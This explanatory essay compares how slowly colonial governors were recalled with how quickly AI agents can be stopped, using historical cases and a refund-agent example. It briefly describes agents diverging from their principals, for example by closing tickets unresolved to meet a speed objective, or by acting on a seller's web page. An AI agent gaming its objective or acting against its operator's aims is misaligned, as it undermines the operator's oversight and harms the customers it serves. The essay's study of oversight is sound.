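# Stopping AI agents in seconds and recalling colonial governors over months: how much the difference in speed helps

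## What do recalling a governor and stopping an AI agent involve?

A colonial governor ruled a distant territory for a European government or trading company, which could end his appointment early by recalling him. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside other software, which lets it use tools and act on other computer systems. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, can stop it. Removing a governor took far longer than stopping an agent does. On 25 October 1776 the directors of the East India Company, the London trading company that then governed Bengal, wrote to Calcutta that they had accepted the resignation of the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and were filling the vacancy. The council in Calcutta read the letter on 19 June 1777, nearly eight months later. An engineer can end a program on a server, even one on another continent, with a one-line command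 that usually takes effect within a second or two.

Removing a governor or an AI agent involves much more than sending the order, and how much the difference in speed helps depends on the rest of the process.

### Governors and recall

In the British colonies the Crown appointed governors on the advice of ministers. From 1801 the minister responsible was the secretary of state for war and the colonies, whose department became known as the Colonial Office. In India the East India Company appointed governors through a court of twenty-four directors elected by its shareholders. The term "home government" refers to the ministers or company directors in Europe who appointed a governor and could remove him.

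When Queen Victoria made Richard Blanshard governor of Vancouver Island in July 1849, the *Commission and Instructions to Richard Blanshard, Governor of Vancouver Island* gave him broad powers. He could pardon offenders, and he could arm the inhabitants and march them against an enemy. He could also make laws and appoint judges with the consent of a council, seven of whose members he chose himself, subject to confirmation from London.

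Governors needed wide powers because nobody in London could answer a question in time. The *Life of Sir George Grey*, a biography of a governor of New Zealand, says a young colony was six months from Britain and had to wait twelve months for a reply, and it calls the colony's governor "practically absolute". Governors offended their superiors when they acted boldly, but the colony came to a standstill if they were timid.

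Distance was only part of the reason. British North America was only weeks away by sea, but its governors also had "nearly unlimited freedom of action" until the mid-1820s, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *The Colonial Office and British North America, 1801–50*. The Colonial Office had too few people to direct them. At the end of 1823, it had one under-secretary, a private secretary, a librarian, ten clerks and a part-time lawyer for the whole empire outside India. Ministers also didn't always want to hear more from governors. Lord Bathurst, secretary of state from 1812 to 1827, reportedly told one who was departing, "let us hear as little of you as possible".

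Removing a governor was legally easy. Blanshard held office "for and during Our will and pleasure", so the Crown could dismiss him at any time without proving that he had done anything wrong. *Responsible government in the Dominions*, a legal treatise on the self-governing colonies, explains that a governor had no legal obligation to obey his instructions, and that his acts remained valid when he disobeyed them. He owed obedience as a duty to his sovereign, who could enforce it by recalling him. A recall therefore ended a governor's power to act but did not undo what he had already done.

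India was an exception for a time. Parliament's Regulating Act of 1773 gave the first governor-general a five-year term, during which only the king could remove him, and only at the request of the East India Company's directors. From 1784, either the Crown or the directors could remove a governor-general without the other's agreement.

### What an AI agent is

A language model takes in text and computes a continuation. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training and normally leaves unchanged while the model is in use. A running copy of a model is called an instance, and many instances can run from the same weights at once. The text an instance works from at a given moment is its context, which includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier steps.

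A model on its own only produces text. Suppose a shop wants one to handle refund requests. The shop's software puts a customer's message into the model's context, and the model produces a request to look up the order. The software looks it up and adds the result to the context. The model then produces a request to pay the customer £40, the software makes the payment, and the loop repeats until the model produces a message that the task is finished. The lookup and the payment are tools. Permissions determine which tools the agent can use, on which accounts and up to what amount.

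*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to the thirty products it catalogues. A system had to work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in the outside world through its tools, and handle underspecified tasks. Nearly all of the thirty relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so agents with different names and operators often run on closely related weights. Stopping an agent is urgent because it can do harm directly, while a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than a hundred researchers, officials and company staff, draws the same distinction between agents and earlier systems, and lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents.

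*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats an agent's permissions as the scope of what its principal has delegated, which makes them the closest equivalent to a governor's commission. They can be much firmer than a governor's instructions were. If the shop caps refunds at £50, the payment software can block a request for £500, whereas a governor's act was still valid when it exceeded his instructions. An instruction in the agent's context to keep refunds small works more like a dispatch from London, because a payment that goes against it still goes through.

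### Pausing, throttling and replacing

Pausing an agent means halting it so that it can resume later. The shop's software stops the loop but keeps the context, so someone can review the afternoon's refunds before letting the agent continue with the same customer. Throttling an agent means limiting how many actions it may take, or how much it may spend, in a given time, for example to twenty refunds an hour. Replacing an agent means giving its task to another instance, version or model.

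A pause suits an operator who suspects that something is wrong but does not yet know what, though it also stops the agent's good work. An operator can set a throttle before the agent starts, without suspecting a problem, but bad refunds will continue at the permitted rate. Replacement can put a better agent in the job, but a fresh instance running from the same weights will have the same tendencies. Operators can also arrange an automatic halt, which a preset rule triggers without waiting for a person.

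Of these controls, a home government had little beyond replacement. It could forbid kinds of action, as Parliament did in 1784 when it barred the governor-general from starting a war without the directors' authority unless an enemy had already begun or prepared one. This is closer to limiting an agent's permissions than to throttling it. Something close to a pause existed at the level below, between a governor and his officials. Blanshard could suspend any office-holder on Vancouver Island until London made its wishes known, and he could do it quickly because he was on the island.

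### Five stages of removal

Removing either a governor or an agent takes the same five stages.

| Stage | Governor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A complaint, report or rumour reaches the home government | A log entry, alert or complaint reaches someone who can stop the agent |
| Decision | Ministers or directors decide whether to recall him | The operator decides whether to stop it, or a preset rule applies |
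| Delivery | A ship carries the order and the governor gives up his office | The command reaches the software and the agent ceases to act |
| Replacement | A deputy or successor takes over | Another instance, version or model takes over, or a person does |
| Repair | The successor and the home government undo what they can | The operator restores files, recovers payments and corrects records |

Harmful conduct by a governor or an AI agent lasts for the sum of three delays. The detection delay runs from the start of the conduct until someone with the power to stop it learns of it. The decision delay runs from then until the order to stop, and the delivery delay runs from the order until the governor or agent has actually stopped. If news of a governor's abuses takes six months to reach London, ministers argue for three months and the order spends six months at sea, the abuses last fifteen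 months. They would still last nine months if the order took effect instantly, because faster delivery shortens only the delivery delay.

Faster communication directly shortens the time an order takes to arrive, but an order's arrival did not always remove a governor. Hastings disowned the agent in London who had offered his resignation, and the judges in Calcutta advised that he had not lost his office merely because the directors' dispatches had arrived. He then proposed that everyone stay in place until a decision came from England. Edmund Burke, who later led the prosecution of Hastings before Parliament, wrote in the charges printed in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke* that this would take no less than a year and a half. Burke was arguing a case, but two long sea voyages would account for most of that time. Hastings stayed in office until 1785. By contrast, an operator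 who controls the machine can end a program without the program's cooperation.

Speed helps less with detection, because somebody has to notice the trouble and write it down before a faster ship can carry the complaint. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography reports that until 1828 the Colonial Office had no idea how much discontent Lord Dalhousie had aroused in Lower Canada, and an Atlantic crossing of some weeks cannot explain that much ignorance. Better information helped. From the 1820s colonies sent home standard volumes of returns known as blue books, in the 1830s London demanded reports on more and more subjects, and clerks read the colonial newspapers. Between 1835 and 1839 ministers removed three North American governors for resisting their policy, decades before a lasting telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic. Mail was also getting faster, so the paperwork was not the only cause. Similarly,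 an AI agent's operator can have a complete log at once but learn nothing from it if no person or program checks it.

Faster communication shortens a decision when the people deciding are waiting for a fact from far away, but not when they are arguing among themselves. According to a confidential Colonial Office paper from about 1850, ministers were meant to support a governor while he seemed to deserve confidence and advise his recall when he no longer did. In practice they could tolerate a great deal. Charles Douglass Smith, whom the Dictionary of Canadian Biography describes as a complete incompetent, stayed in charge of Prince Edward Island until he had nearly caused a minor uprising. In 1782 the House of Commons called for Hastings's recall and the company's directors voted for it, but the shareholders overruled them. Everyone in that dispute was already in London. An operator's staff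 can also disagree about whether an odd pattern of refunds comes from a fault or a busy day.

How quickly a governor could be replaced depended mostly on who was already in the colony. Under Blanshard's commission, if he died or left the island and nobody held an appointment to act for him, the senior member of the council took over at once. A successor from Britain still had to make the voyage. A second instance of a model can start almost immediately if the operator has somewhere to run it and can hand over the task.

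Speed helps least with repairing harm already done. The Crown could disallow a colonial law, but under Blanshard's commission the law became void only "from thenceforth", once word of the disallowance had reached the governor. A faster message would have ended a bad law sooner, but it would not have reversed what people had already suffered under it. Likewise, stopping the shop's agent prevents further wrong payments but does not recover the earlier ones.

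### The principal-agent problem

Both cases involve what economists call a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it and cannot fully observe what the agent does. "Agent" here covers governors as well as programs. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave a standard account in 1976, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends something on assurances of good conduct, and a residual loss remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. The blue books were a form of monitoring, and the oaths Blanshard had to swear were assurances. *The Agency Problem of Empire* applies the theory to British governors and attributes the seriousness of the problem to their distance, in miles and in communication time.

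Writers disagree about how well the theory fits AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) keeps the usual assumption that the agent's motivations differ from the principal's, and expects AI to make matters more complicated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own but can still act against its principal's aims, for two reasons. Nobody can write an objective out completely, so an agent told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved. An agent may also act on information, such as a seller's web page, that its principal never sees and would have rejected. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points to dispositions, inherited or developed, that diverge from the principal's aims. The disagreement probably matters little for stopping an agent, since on any of these accounts a stop limits how long the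 divergence lasts. It matters more for choosing a replacement, because a badly written objective will mislead the next agent as well.

Stopping an AI agent quickly helps most when someone notices the trouble early, can halt the agent without doing much harm, and can replace it without difficulty. But the harm may be complete before anyone with the power to act learns of it. Stopping the agent may also do damage if it is halfway through work that other people depend on. Replacing it may be difficult because of its state, which is everything it has accumulated that affects what happens next, including its weights, context, stored memory and permissions, the files it has left behind and the commitments it has made. A replacement may lack something useful in that state, or may inherit whatever caused the trouble.

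## How long did it take to recall a colonial governor?

In 1777, an order removing a governor took nearly eight months to reach Bengal by sailing ship. By 1844, news of a recall reached Calcutta in just over seven weeks, and in 1880 a telegram could reach Cape Town within a day or so. Ministers and directors took between two weeks and more than a year to decide, and they did not decide faster as messages got faster.

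Three cases show what took time in recalling a governor. The East India Company tried to replace Warren Hastings in 1776, and in 1844 it dismissed a later governor-general of India, Lord Ellenborough. In 1859 the Colonial Office recalled Sir George Grey from the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa.

| | Hastings | Ellenborough | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | His agent offers his resignation, 10 October 1776 | Recall first proposed, about six months before the vote | Ministers send a warning, 5 May 1859 |
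| Order | 25 October 1776 | 24 April 1844 | 4 June 1859 |
| News reaches the governor | 19 June 1777, after 237 days | 15 June 1844, after 52 days | July or August 1859 |
| Governor gives up his post | Refuses, and stays until 1785 | 15 June 1844 | 20 August 1859, 77 days after the order |
| Lasting replacement | None until 1785 | Sir Henry Hardinge, 23 July 1844, 90 days after the order | Grey himself returns, 4 July 1860 |

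### Warren Hastings, 1776–77

The directors took about a fortnight to decide. On 10 October 1776 Lauchlan Macleane, Hastings's agent in London, told them that Hastings wished to resign and asked them to fill the vacancy. When they asked what authority he had for saying so, Macleane replied that his papers also dealt with confidential matters, and offered to show them to any three directors. The three who read them reported on 23 October that Hastings had written, in his own hand, that he would not stay in Bengal unless he obtained certain conditions, which the three saw no likelihood of his getting. Two other men vouched that Hastings had told Macleane to resign for him. The directors accepted the resignation unanimously and chose Edward Wheler for the empty seat on the council. They put the news in a postscript to their letter of 25 October.

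These details come from the charges drawn up by Burke, which quote the company's letters and minutes at length.

The papers that persuaded the directors dated from Macleane's departure from Bengal, and Hastings's position had changed since then. For about two years, three of the four other members of his council had outvoted him. One of the three, George Monson, died in September 1776, and from then on Hastings could decide any question with his casting vote. The directors wrote to Calcutta a month later, before news of the death could have reached them. By the time their letter arrived, Hastings had been in control for nine months and wanted to keep his job.

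When the council read the letter, Hastings made no move to leave. General John Clavering, who commanded the army and was next in line, wrote to him the next day demanding the keys of the fort and the treasuries. When Hastings refused, Clavering took the oath as governor-general in front of his one remaining ally, Philip Francis. Hastings and Richard Barwell held a rival council in another room and wrote to the garrison commanders and provincial officials, telling them to obey only orders signed by Hastings or a majority of his council.

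For a day or two Bengal had two governments. Both sides then agreed to consult the judges of the Supreme Court in Calcutta, who advised them as individuals because the court had no power to rule on the matter. The judges sided with Hastings, and Clavering and Francis gave way on 21 June. Hastings and Barwell then resolved that Clavering had forfeited his existing posts by claiming the higher one, and they backed down only when the judges advised against that as well.

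Nobody in Calcutta had both the authority and the means to make Hastings leave. He also had a legal argument. The act of 1773 recognised four ways in which a seat on the council could fall vacant: death, removal, resignation and promotion. The king had not removed him, and he denied having resigned. Clavering died in August 1777. Wheler came out expecting to be governor-general but got an ordinary seat on the council instead. When Hastings's five-year term ran out, the authorities in London reappointed him.

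Hastings's case is useful for measuring how long the mail took, but it is a poor guide to how long a recall took, because the directors were accepting his resignation rather than dismissing him. A faster ship would probably have helped them less than being able to ask Hastings what he wanted. They spent two weeks examining papers and witnesses in London because an answer from Calcutta would have taken more than a year.

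When the home government could not enforce a recall, its much smaller orders lost force too. On 18 October 1780 the directors told the council in Calcutta to stop paying extra allowances to Sir Eyre Coote, the new commander of the army. The council passed the order on 191 days later, on 27 April 1781. According to Burke, the payments went on for about three more years at the expense of the ruler of Oudh, an Indian ally of the company, on Hastings's private instructions. Burke also lists several contracts that Hastings granted in breach of the company's rules. The directors condemned a number of them and ordered him to cancel one, for feeding the company's elephants, for which he had turned down a bid nearly thirty per cent lower. Burke found no sign that any of them had been cancelled.

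### Lord Ellenborough, 1844

The directors almost certainly dismissed Ellenborough on 24 April 1844, though accounts differ. On 23 April the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, wrote to Queen Victoria that he expected the directors to vote for the recall "to-morrow". In a later account, Peel announced the recall to the House of Commons on 21 April, but that was a Sunday and two days before his letter. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, lists the recall in the Commons' business for Friday 26 April.

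The directors had been considering Ellenborough's recall for months. Joseph Hume, a radical member of Parliament, wanted the government to publish its correspondence with the company. In a speech recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 7 May 1844, he cited a statement by the Duke of Wellington, then a minister, that someone had proposed the recall at least six months earlier. The directors had passed a resolution that time instead of recalling him. A file in the India Office Records' *Miscellaneous correspondence regarding the recall of Lord Ellenborough as Governor General* begins on 29 March 1844, nearly four weeks before the vote.

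Ellenborough had expected his recall for even longer. Hamilton writes in *Edward Law, Earl of Ellenborough* (1892) that from November 1842 Ellenborough was ready to receive it by every mail. He had then been in India for nine months. He wrote to the directors with open contempt and spent large sums on barracks without their approval. His wars in Sindh and Gwalior added to the quarrel. Information was also part of the problem. For several months in 1842 he hid his correspondence with his generals in Afghanistan even from his own council, because he thought its members would leak it. The directors got much of their news from the company's civil servants in India, who disliked him.

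Everyone in this argument could find out what the others thought without waiting for a ship. In 1833 ministers had considered taking a veto over the directors' recalls, but they dropped the idea when the company objected. Peel's government could therefore only try to persuade the directors not to recall Ellenborough, and it failed. All twenty-three directors who attended voted for recall, and the twenty-fourth was ill. The Queen thought the decision "very unwise at this critical moment". By Hume's count, Wellington accused the directors of indiscretion six times in one short speech. On 5 May Peel asked the Queen for permission to tell Ellenborough, by the mail then leaving, that she meant to make him an earl.

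Ellenborough told the Queen that the news of his removal reached him on 15 June, 52 days after the vote. Most people who heard the news seem to have thought it was a hoax. It probably waited in London for up to twelve of the 52 days. The Singapore Free Press of 11 July carried a report that an express with the May mail had brought word of the recall, and commented on the choice of Hardinge as successor. According to The Spectator, the directors appointed Hardinge on 6 May, so a mail carrying news of his appointment cannot have left before then. That leaves about forty days for the journey.

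Forty days was possible because travellers and letters could take a steamer to Egypt, cross to Suez by land and board another steamer for India, a route known as the overland route. Ellenborough had gone out two and a half years earlier in a sailing frigate, which had to go round Africa. Hamilton describes a tedious voyage of five months, but also places him at a farewell dinner on 3 November 1841 and off Madras on 21 February 1842, which allows 110 days at most.

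Unlike Hastings, Ellenborough did not resist. On his advice, letters went out at once to the Indian courts, assuring their rulers that the company's policy would stay the same. After losing his office, he disputed the directors' reasons in a letter to the minister responsible for India. William Wilberforce Bird, a senior member of the council, took charge in the meantime. Hardinge was still in London on 22 May, when, according to The Spectator, he took his oath and dined with the directors. A steamer was ordered to wait for him at Suez until 1 July, and he took over in Calcutta on 23 July.

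The law had a lot to do with Ellenborough's readiness to go. The directors clearly had the power to dismiss him and had used it, and he could not claim, as Hastings had, that an agent had misrepresented him. He also had the prospect of an earldom.

### Sir George Grey, 1859–60

The Colonial Office moved much faster against Grey. In March 1859 he opened the Cape parliament with a speech urging it to take steps towards a federation of the South African states. He had not waited for approval from London, where ministers opposed the idea. On 5 May, before they knew about the speech, they sent him a dispatch expressing dissatisfaction with his conduct. The *Life of Sir George Grey* says it must have arrived too late to restrain him. After learning what he had said, they recalled him on 4 June.

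Mail steamers then took five or six weeks to reach the Cape. Grey could not have read the warning and replied to it in the thirty days before his recall, and may not even have received it. To give a governor a fair chance to improve, ministers had to wait about three months for a warning to reach him and evidence of better behaviour to come back. If they thought he might do serious damage in that time, dismissing him was safer, so slow mail not only delayed the home government's decision but also made it harder to respond in a measured way.

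Grey had heard the rumours and had already written to the secretary of state, asking ministers to tell him plainly if they were thinking of recalling him. He came to believe that Lord Carnarvon, a junior minister standing in for a sick superior, had really made the decision, and that the Queen had resisted it. The *Life* repeats both points as Grey's own view.

The ministry that recalled Grey fell on 11 June 1859, a week after giving the order. The order was still on its way, and no message could overtake it. Grey took the decision as final, gave up his household and sailed on 20 August. As his ship approached Southampton, a reporter came aboard and told him that the government had changed and he would get his post back. He returned to the Cape on 4 July 1860, more than ten months after he had left.

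Slow delivery could also make a recall last too long. The new ministers wanted Grey at the Cape, but they could not cancel the order in time, and the colony did without him for most of a year. Speed helps to stop misconduct, but it also reduces the harm of a mistaken stop. An operator who pauses an AI agent on a false suspicion can often let it resume within minutes.

### Did recall take years?

In these cases, orders took weeks or months to arrive, not years. Around 1780, a letter from London took six to eight months to reach Calcutta and take effect, judging by Hastings's supposed resignation and Coote's allowances. By 1844 the journey took about forty days.

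If the directors decided to stop an abuse in Bengal the day they heard of it, the news and their order would still each have taken one voyage. Stopping the abuse would therefore have taken sixteen months with eight-month voyages, and less than three months with forty-day ones.

The share of time taken up by voyages rather than deliberation varied a great deal. 252 days passed between Macleane's offer and the reading of the letter in Calcutta, and the letter was in transit for all but fifteen of them. In Ellenborough's case, about 235 days passed between the first known proposal to recall him and the arrival of the news. Delivery, including the wait for the mail, took 52 of those days, or a little over a fifth. If the order had taken effect instantly, he would have left office in April 1844 rather than June. If the directors had recalled him when someone first proposed it, he would have left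 before the end of 1843, even with the slow mail.

A recall order sent at the beginning of November 1843 might have prevented the two battles that Ellenborough's army fought against Gwalior on 29 December. It could have reached Calcutta by the middle of December, but by then Ellenborough was in northern India and his troops were already gathering. It is hard to say whether a deputy would have called off the campaign. Even an order that arrived instantly in April 1844 would have come nearly four months after the battles.

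The home government was slow to find out what had happened partly because it depended on the governor to tell it. Burke's charges include an example. In a letter to the directors dated 22 May 1782, Hastings admitted receiving nearly £200,000 from sources he did not name and said he had turned it over to the company's use. He did not send the letter until 16 December. The directors eventually replied that they could not understand his account and asked him to explain. Their request reached Bengal in August 1784. Hastings left India the following February without answering it, and wrote from England in July 1785 that he had been busy and the matter had slipped his memory.

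More than three years passed between the date on Hastings's letter and his reply, and voyages can account for only about half of that time. He held on to his own letter for nearly seven months and left the directors' request unanswered for about six months before he sailed. These delays show that a governor could slow an inquiry into his own conduct without breaking off correspondence. Faster ships would not have changed that, but an independent source of information in Calcutta might have. The delays do not prove that Hastings was guilty, although Burke thought they did.

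Grey's recall was quick because ministers needed no inquiry. He had made his offence public in a speech, and they already had a list of complaints against him. About five months passed between the speech and his departure, and the two steamer journeys took up roughly half of that time.

Recalling some governors did take years, counting from when the home government first had cause for concern. Ellenborough served for nineteen months after he began to expect his dismissal. Slow sea travel does not explain all of that time. Distance delayed decisions, but it also made them harder. In 1776 the directors had to guess what Hastings wanted, and in 1859 ministers had to guess whether Grey would heed a warning.

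### What the telegraph changed

The telegraph cut delivery times to days and then to hours, but it reached some colonies much later than others. A lasting cable joined Britain to North America in 1866. Messages could go to India by wire from 1865, but the first route relied on Ottoman land lines, and messages sent that way often took days and arrived garbled. After new lines opened in 1870, messages normally arrived within hours. The Cape had no cable until the end of 1879.

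In principle, this dealt with several of the problems Hastings and Grey had posed. Directors could have asked Hastings whether he meant to resign. Ministers could have told Grey to stop, checked whether he obeyed, and cancelled his recall when the government changed.

Contemporaries complained that people could not argue by telegraph. Telegrams were expensive, and when the Atlantic cable opened the minimum charge was £20 for twenty words. A minister could dismiss a governor in a single line, but a governor defending a complicated policy needed pages, which still came by steamer. Ministers had to either decide based on a few terse sentences or wait for the mail, in which case the cable saved them very little time. An order to stop needs few words, so the complaint applies less to the order than to the decision behind it.

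The recall of Sir Bartle Frere from the Cape is a useful test because the telegraph cable reached the colony partway through the affair. Frere became governor in 1877 and, as high commissioner, was also in charge of British policy across southern Africa. Ministers wanted to avoid a war with the Zulu kingdom while they faced trouble in Afghanistan. In November 1878 the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, wrote to the prime minister that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph, and was not sure he could with one.

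On 11 December 1878 Frere's representatives gave the Zulus an ultimatum that their king could hardly accept, and ministers in London learned its terms only afterwards. British troops invaded in January 1879, and on the 22nd a Zulu army destroyed a British force at Isandlwana. The news took twenty days to reach London, arriving on 11 February, because a steamer had to carry it to an Atlantic island before anyone could telegraph it.

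A telegraph lets a superior answer a question at once, but the subordinate still decides whether to ask it. A cable to the Cape in 1878 would have let ministers forbid the ultimatum only if Frere had told them about it first. He had good reason not to, since he thought the war necessary and knew that they did not want it. Hicks Beach therefore seems right to have doubted that a cable would have been enough.

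The government then took far longer to decide to remove Frere than any ship took to make the voyage. In March 1879 it censured him publicly but left him in office. In May it gave control of Natal, the Transvaal and the war to a general, Sir Garnet Wolseley, and Frere stayed at the Cape with reduced powers. The cable opened at the end of the year. In April 1880 the Liberals came to power under William Gladstone, who had denounced the war in opposition, and many of his supporters expected him to dismiss Frere immediately. Gladstone kept him on, hoping Frere could still persuade the Cape to join a South African federation. In June the Cape parliament refused to take up the plan, and on 1 August the government recalled Frere by telegram.

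The recall came nearly twenty months after the ultimatum and a hundred days after Gladstone took office. Sending it by steamer would have added about three weeks. Slow communication, which *The Agency Problem of Empire* treats as central to London's weak control over its governors, explains the start of the Zulu war fairly well but very little of the delay in removing the governor who started it. Two successive governments knew what he had done and decided he was still useful.

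The handover still took months, even though the recall was sent by telegram. Frere sailed from Cape Town in mid-September, about six weeks after the telegram. His permanent successor, Sir Hercules Robinson, had been governing New Zealand and did not arrive until January 1881, so temporary administrators ran the colony for four months.

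## What did a new governor lack, and what did replacing the old one change?

A governor who came straight from Europe could read his predecessor's letters and treaties, but he seldom knew whom to believe. Replacing a governor could change a colony's policy within months, but it did not remove the debts and armies the old governor had left behind, or the alliances that British power had come to depend on.

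The East India Company's government in 1805 is an example of both. Lord Wellesley, governor-general since 1798, had been fighting the Maratha rulers of central India and taking smaller princes under the Company's protection. The directors and ministers in London wanted to stop expanding, so they sent Lord Cornwallis, who had governed India before, to replace Wellesley. Cornwallis landed in Calcutta on 30 July 1805 and died on 5 October. Sir George Barlow, the senior member of the council, took over and governed until 1807.

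### What a newcomer did not know

Indian courts conducted much of their diplomacy in Persian, so most newcomers needed translators. They also needed other people's contacts. In 1805 the Company wanted peace with Sindhia, one of the main Maratha rulers, but did not want to be the first to ask. The British learned that a former secretary of Sindhia's, who had helped negotiate an earlier treaty, was living in Delhi after fleeing a hostile minister. Colonel John Malcolm, the army's chief negotiator, invited him to the British camp. The two arranged for one of the secretary's relatives, who still worked for Sindhia, to hint that an approach would go well, and Sindhia made the first move. The story comes from *Administration of Lord Cornwallis and Sir George Barlow, 1805–7*, a chapter of a Victorian history of India whose author admired Wellesley. A governor fresh from London could have read the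 earlier treaty, but he could not have learned from it where to find the secretary or which relative to use.

A newcomer also had to learn which subordinates to check. Soon after Sir John Cradock arrived in Madras as commander-in-chief, he got permission to collect the army's regulations into a code, provided he added no rules without the government's approval. His adjutant-general added several anyway, and the governor, Lord William Bentinck, approved the code as a formality without knowing about them. The new rules banned caste marks on parade and prescribed a turban that Indian soldiers thought looked like a European hat. On 10 July 1806 the Indian troops at Vellore mutinied and killed more than eighty European soldiers and thirteen officers. The family of Tipu, the defeated ruler of Mysore, lived in the fort and also encouraged the revolt. Cradock's inexperience is only part of the explanation,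 because his own staff wrote the rules.

Much of what a governor knew was still available after he left. Minutes, treaties and accounts stayed in Calcutta, and copies went to London, where permanent officials served for decades. The philosopher John Stuart Mill worked for the Company there from 1823 to 1858, and drafted about one dispatch a week on relations with the Indian princes, according to *John Stuart Mill and Royal India* (2009). Mill never went to India, but in his autobiography, quoted in *Mill on India*, he says that within a few years he was qualified to run that correspondence. A diligent reader could evidently learn a great deal from the records. But a governor could leave gaps in them, as Ellenborough did when he hid his letters to his generals from his own council.

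It was easier to tell a new governor about a promise than to get him to keep it. The raja of Jaipur had joined Wellesley's alliances, then wavered when Holkar, another Maratha ruler, seemed to be beating the British. Wellesley told Cornwallis that the raja had lost his right to British protection. But Lord Lake, who commanded the army, had since promised to restore it if the raja resisted Holkar, and the raja had done so and helped British troops pursue Holkar. Cornwallis assured Lake that he would treat any such pledge as sacred. Barlow heard all this from Lake but withdrew the protection anyway, citing the raja's earlier lapse. The raja had relied on Cornwallis and Lake to keep the promise, but by early 1806 Cornwallis was dead and Lake had resigned his political powers in protest.

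### Who governed in the meantime

In India, as on Vancouver Island, the senior member of the council took over at once when a governor died. Lord Melville, who had recommended every governor-general appointed between 1784 and 1801, told the House of Lords that the stand-in would normally govern for about a year, while the news went to London and a successor came out (Hansard, 8 July 1806). Barlow needed no time to learn the job, because he had served for twenty-eight years and had run several of the most important departments in Calcutta.

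The drawback was that a deputy on the spot had usually taken sides. Clavering had opposed Hastings, whereas Barlow had helped Wellesley build the alliances and lost his chance of succeeding him when London turned against the alliances. A few months before Cornwallis died, senior ministers had called Barlow's appointment "out of the question".

Once in charge, Barlow dissolved the alliances he had helped to make. His defenders said he acted from a sense of duty once he knew what London wanted, according to IANS's *The Barlow Affair of 1806*. Philip Francis, a member of the House of Commons, accused him of neglecting his duty earlier by going along with Wellesley. The Victorian history suggests that losing the succession may have changed his mind. Whatever his reason, his record under Wellesley was a poor guide to how he would govern.

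London could choose a different stopgap if it planned ahead. Before Wellesley arrived in India, Melville had sent the commander-in-chief a commission to govern for a few months, so that no Company servant would do so. Nobody made a similar arrangement for Cornwallis, who was sixty-seven. Lord Grenville, a minister in the government that took office in early 1806, called the omission criminal neglect and said that people in London had generally expected Cornwallis to die on the voyage or soon after. Lord Hawkesbury, who had often spoken with Cornwallis before he sailed, replied that he had never known a man more likely to live.

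### The dispute over Barlow

News of Cornwallis's death reached London at the end of January 1806, just as the government was changing. The new ministers recommended Barlow, and the directors gave him the full powers of a governor-general on 25 February. On 8 March the directors learned that the ministers wanted someone else, but they refused the ministers' first choice, Lord Lauderdale. At the end of May the king cancelled Barlow's commission, the first use of the Crown's 1784 power to remove a governor-general. The two sides then settled on Lord Minto.

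Melville argued that Barlow should stay for at least another six months. Barlow was partway through negotiations, and he still had to decide which princes should receive the conquered land that the Company was giving up. Removing him so soon would look like a disgrace, and people in India would wonder what he had done. Melville also worried about the Company servants below Barlow. If only men of rank could govern, a servant might rise from clerk to merchant to collector of the salt duties, but he could never hope for the highest post.

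Grenville replied that men from outside the Company, including Cornwallis and Wellesley, had governed India well. He said ministers had meant Barlow's appointment to be temporary, and had to be free to choose someone they trusted without telling Parliament what their objections were. Minto denied that changing governors would leave India without a government, because the council would carry on, as it would if a governor died or resigned without warning. The Earl of Buckinghamshire pointed out that Melville himself had always recommended outsiders.

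The quarrel was about Wellesley's record as well as local experience. The directors liked Barlow because he was undoing Wellesley's work, while Grenville thought Wellesley's government the most splendid India had ever known. Minto had already learned about India from documents and debates, much as Mill later did. *Lord Minto's Administration, 1807–1810* notes that he had helped to prosecute Hastings and had spent a year as head of the Board of Control, the government body that supervised the Company.

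Melville weakened his case by conceding that the directors themselves had always thought a talented man of rank would be the best choice, because he would arrive without favourites among the Company's servants. Modern evidence gives this some support. In *Organization of the State*, Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021) examined the careers of 1,471 senior Indian civil servants between 1975 and 2005, using a rule that sent some of them to their home states. Those who served at home had a reputation for being less effective, and the authorities were more likely to suspend them.

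Other studies suggest that local ties can help. *Bureaucracy*, a review by Xu, Deserranno and colleagues (2023), cites work on colonial India during the 1918 influenza pandemic, which found that local administrators provided better relief and fewer people died. It also cites evidence that officials with local roots provide more schools. Local ties seem to help when an official needs to know what people lack and to do harm when powerful people can press him for favours, and a governor-general faced both situations.

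### Does experience of a place improve performance?

In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) studied British colonial governors between 1854 and 1966. The data cover 456 governors in 70 colonies but leave out India, which a separate department ran. Xu's 2017 working paper describes the data in more detail. Xu counted a governor as connected to the colonial secretary if the two shared ancestors, both held hereditary titles, both went to Eton, or both went to Oxford or Cambridge.

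Colonial secretaries changed about every three years, while governors had six-year terms. A governor could therefore gain or lose a connection to the secretary while staying in the same colony, and Xu compared each governor's results with and without one. Ministers chose governors at their own discretion until 1930, and in that period a governor raised about 4% less revenue a year when he was connected. He also granted more tax exemptions and spent less on public works. Connected governors earned about 10% more, because ministers moved them to better-paid colonies. Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments.

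Xu's study measures patronage, so it is only indirect evidence about local knowledge. Xu compares each governor with himself in the same post, deliberately leaving out differences in how well governors knew their colonies. The study does show that a governor could do worse just because the minister in London had changed, even when he knew his colony at least as well as before.

The six-year term also meant that the Colonial Office regularly moved governors just as they had come to know a place. In 1955 the colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, defended the same practice for other colonial staff. He admitted in Hansard's *Oversea Civil Service Transfers* that transfers might mean some loss of continuity, but said that wider experience far outweighed it.

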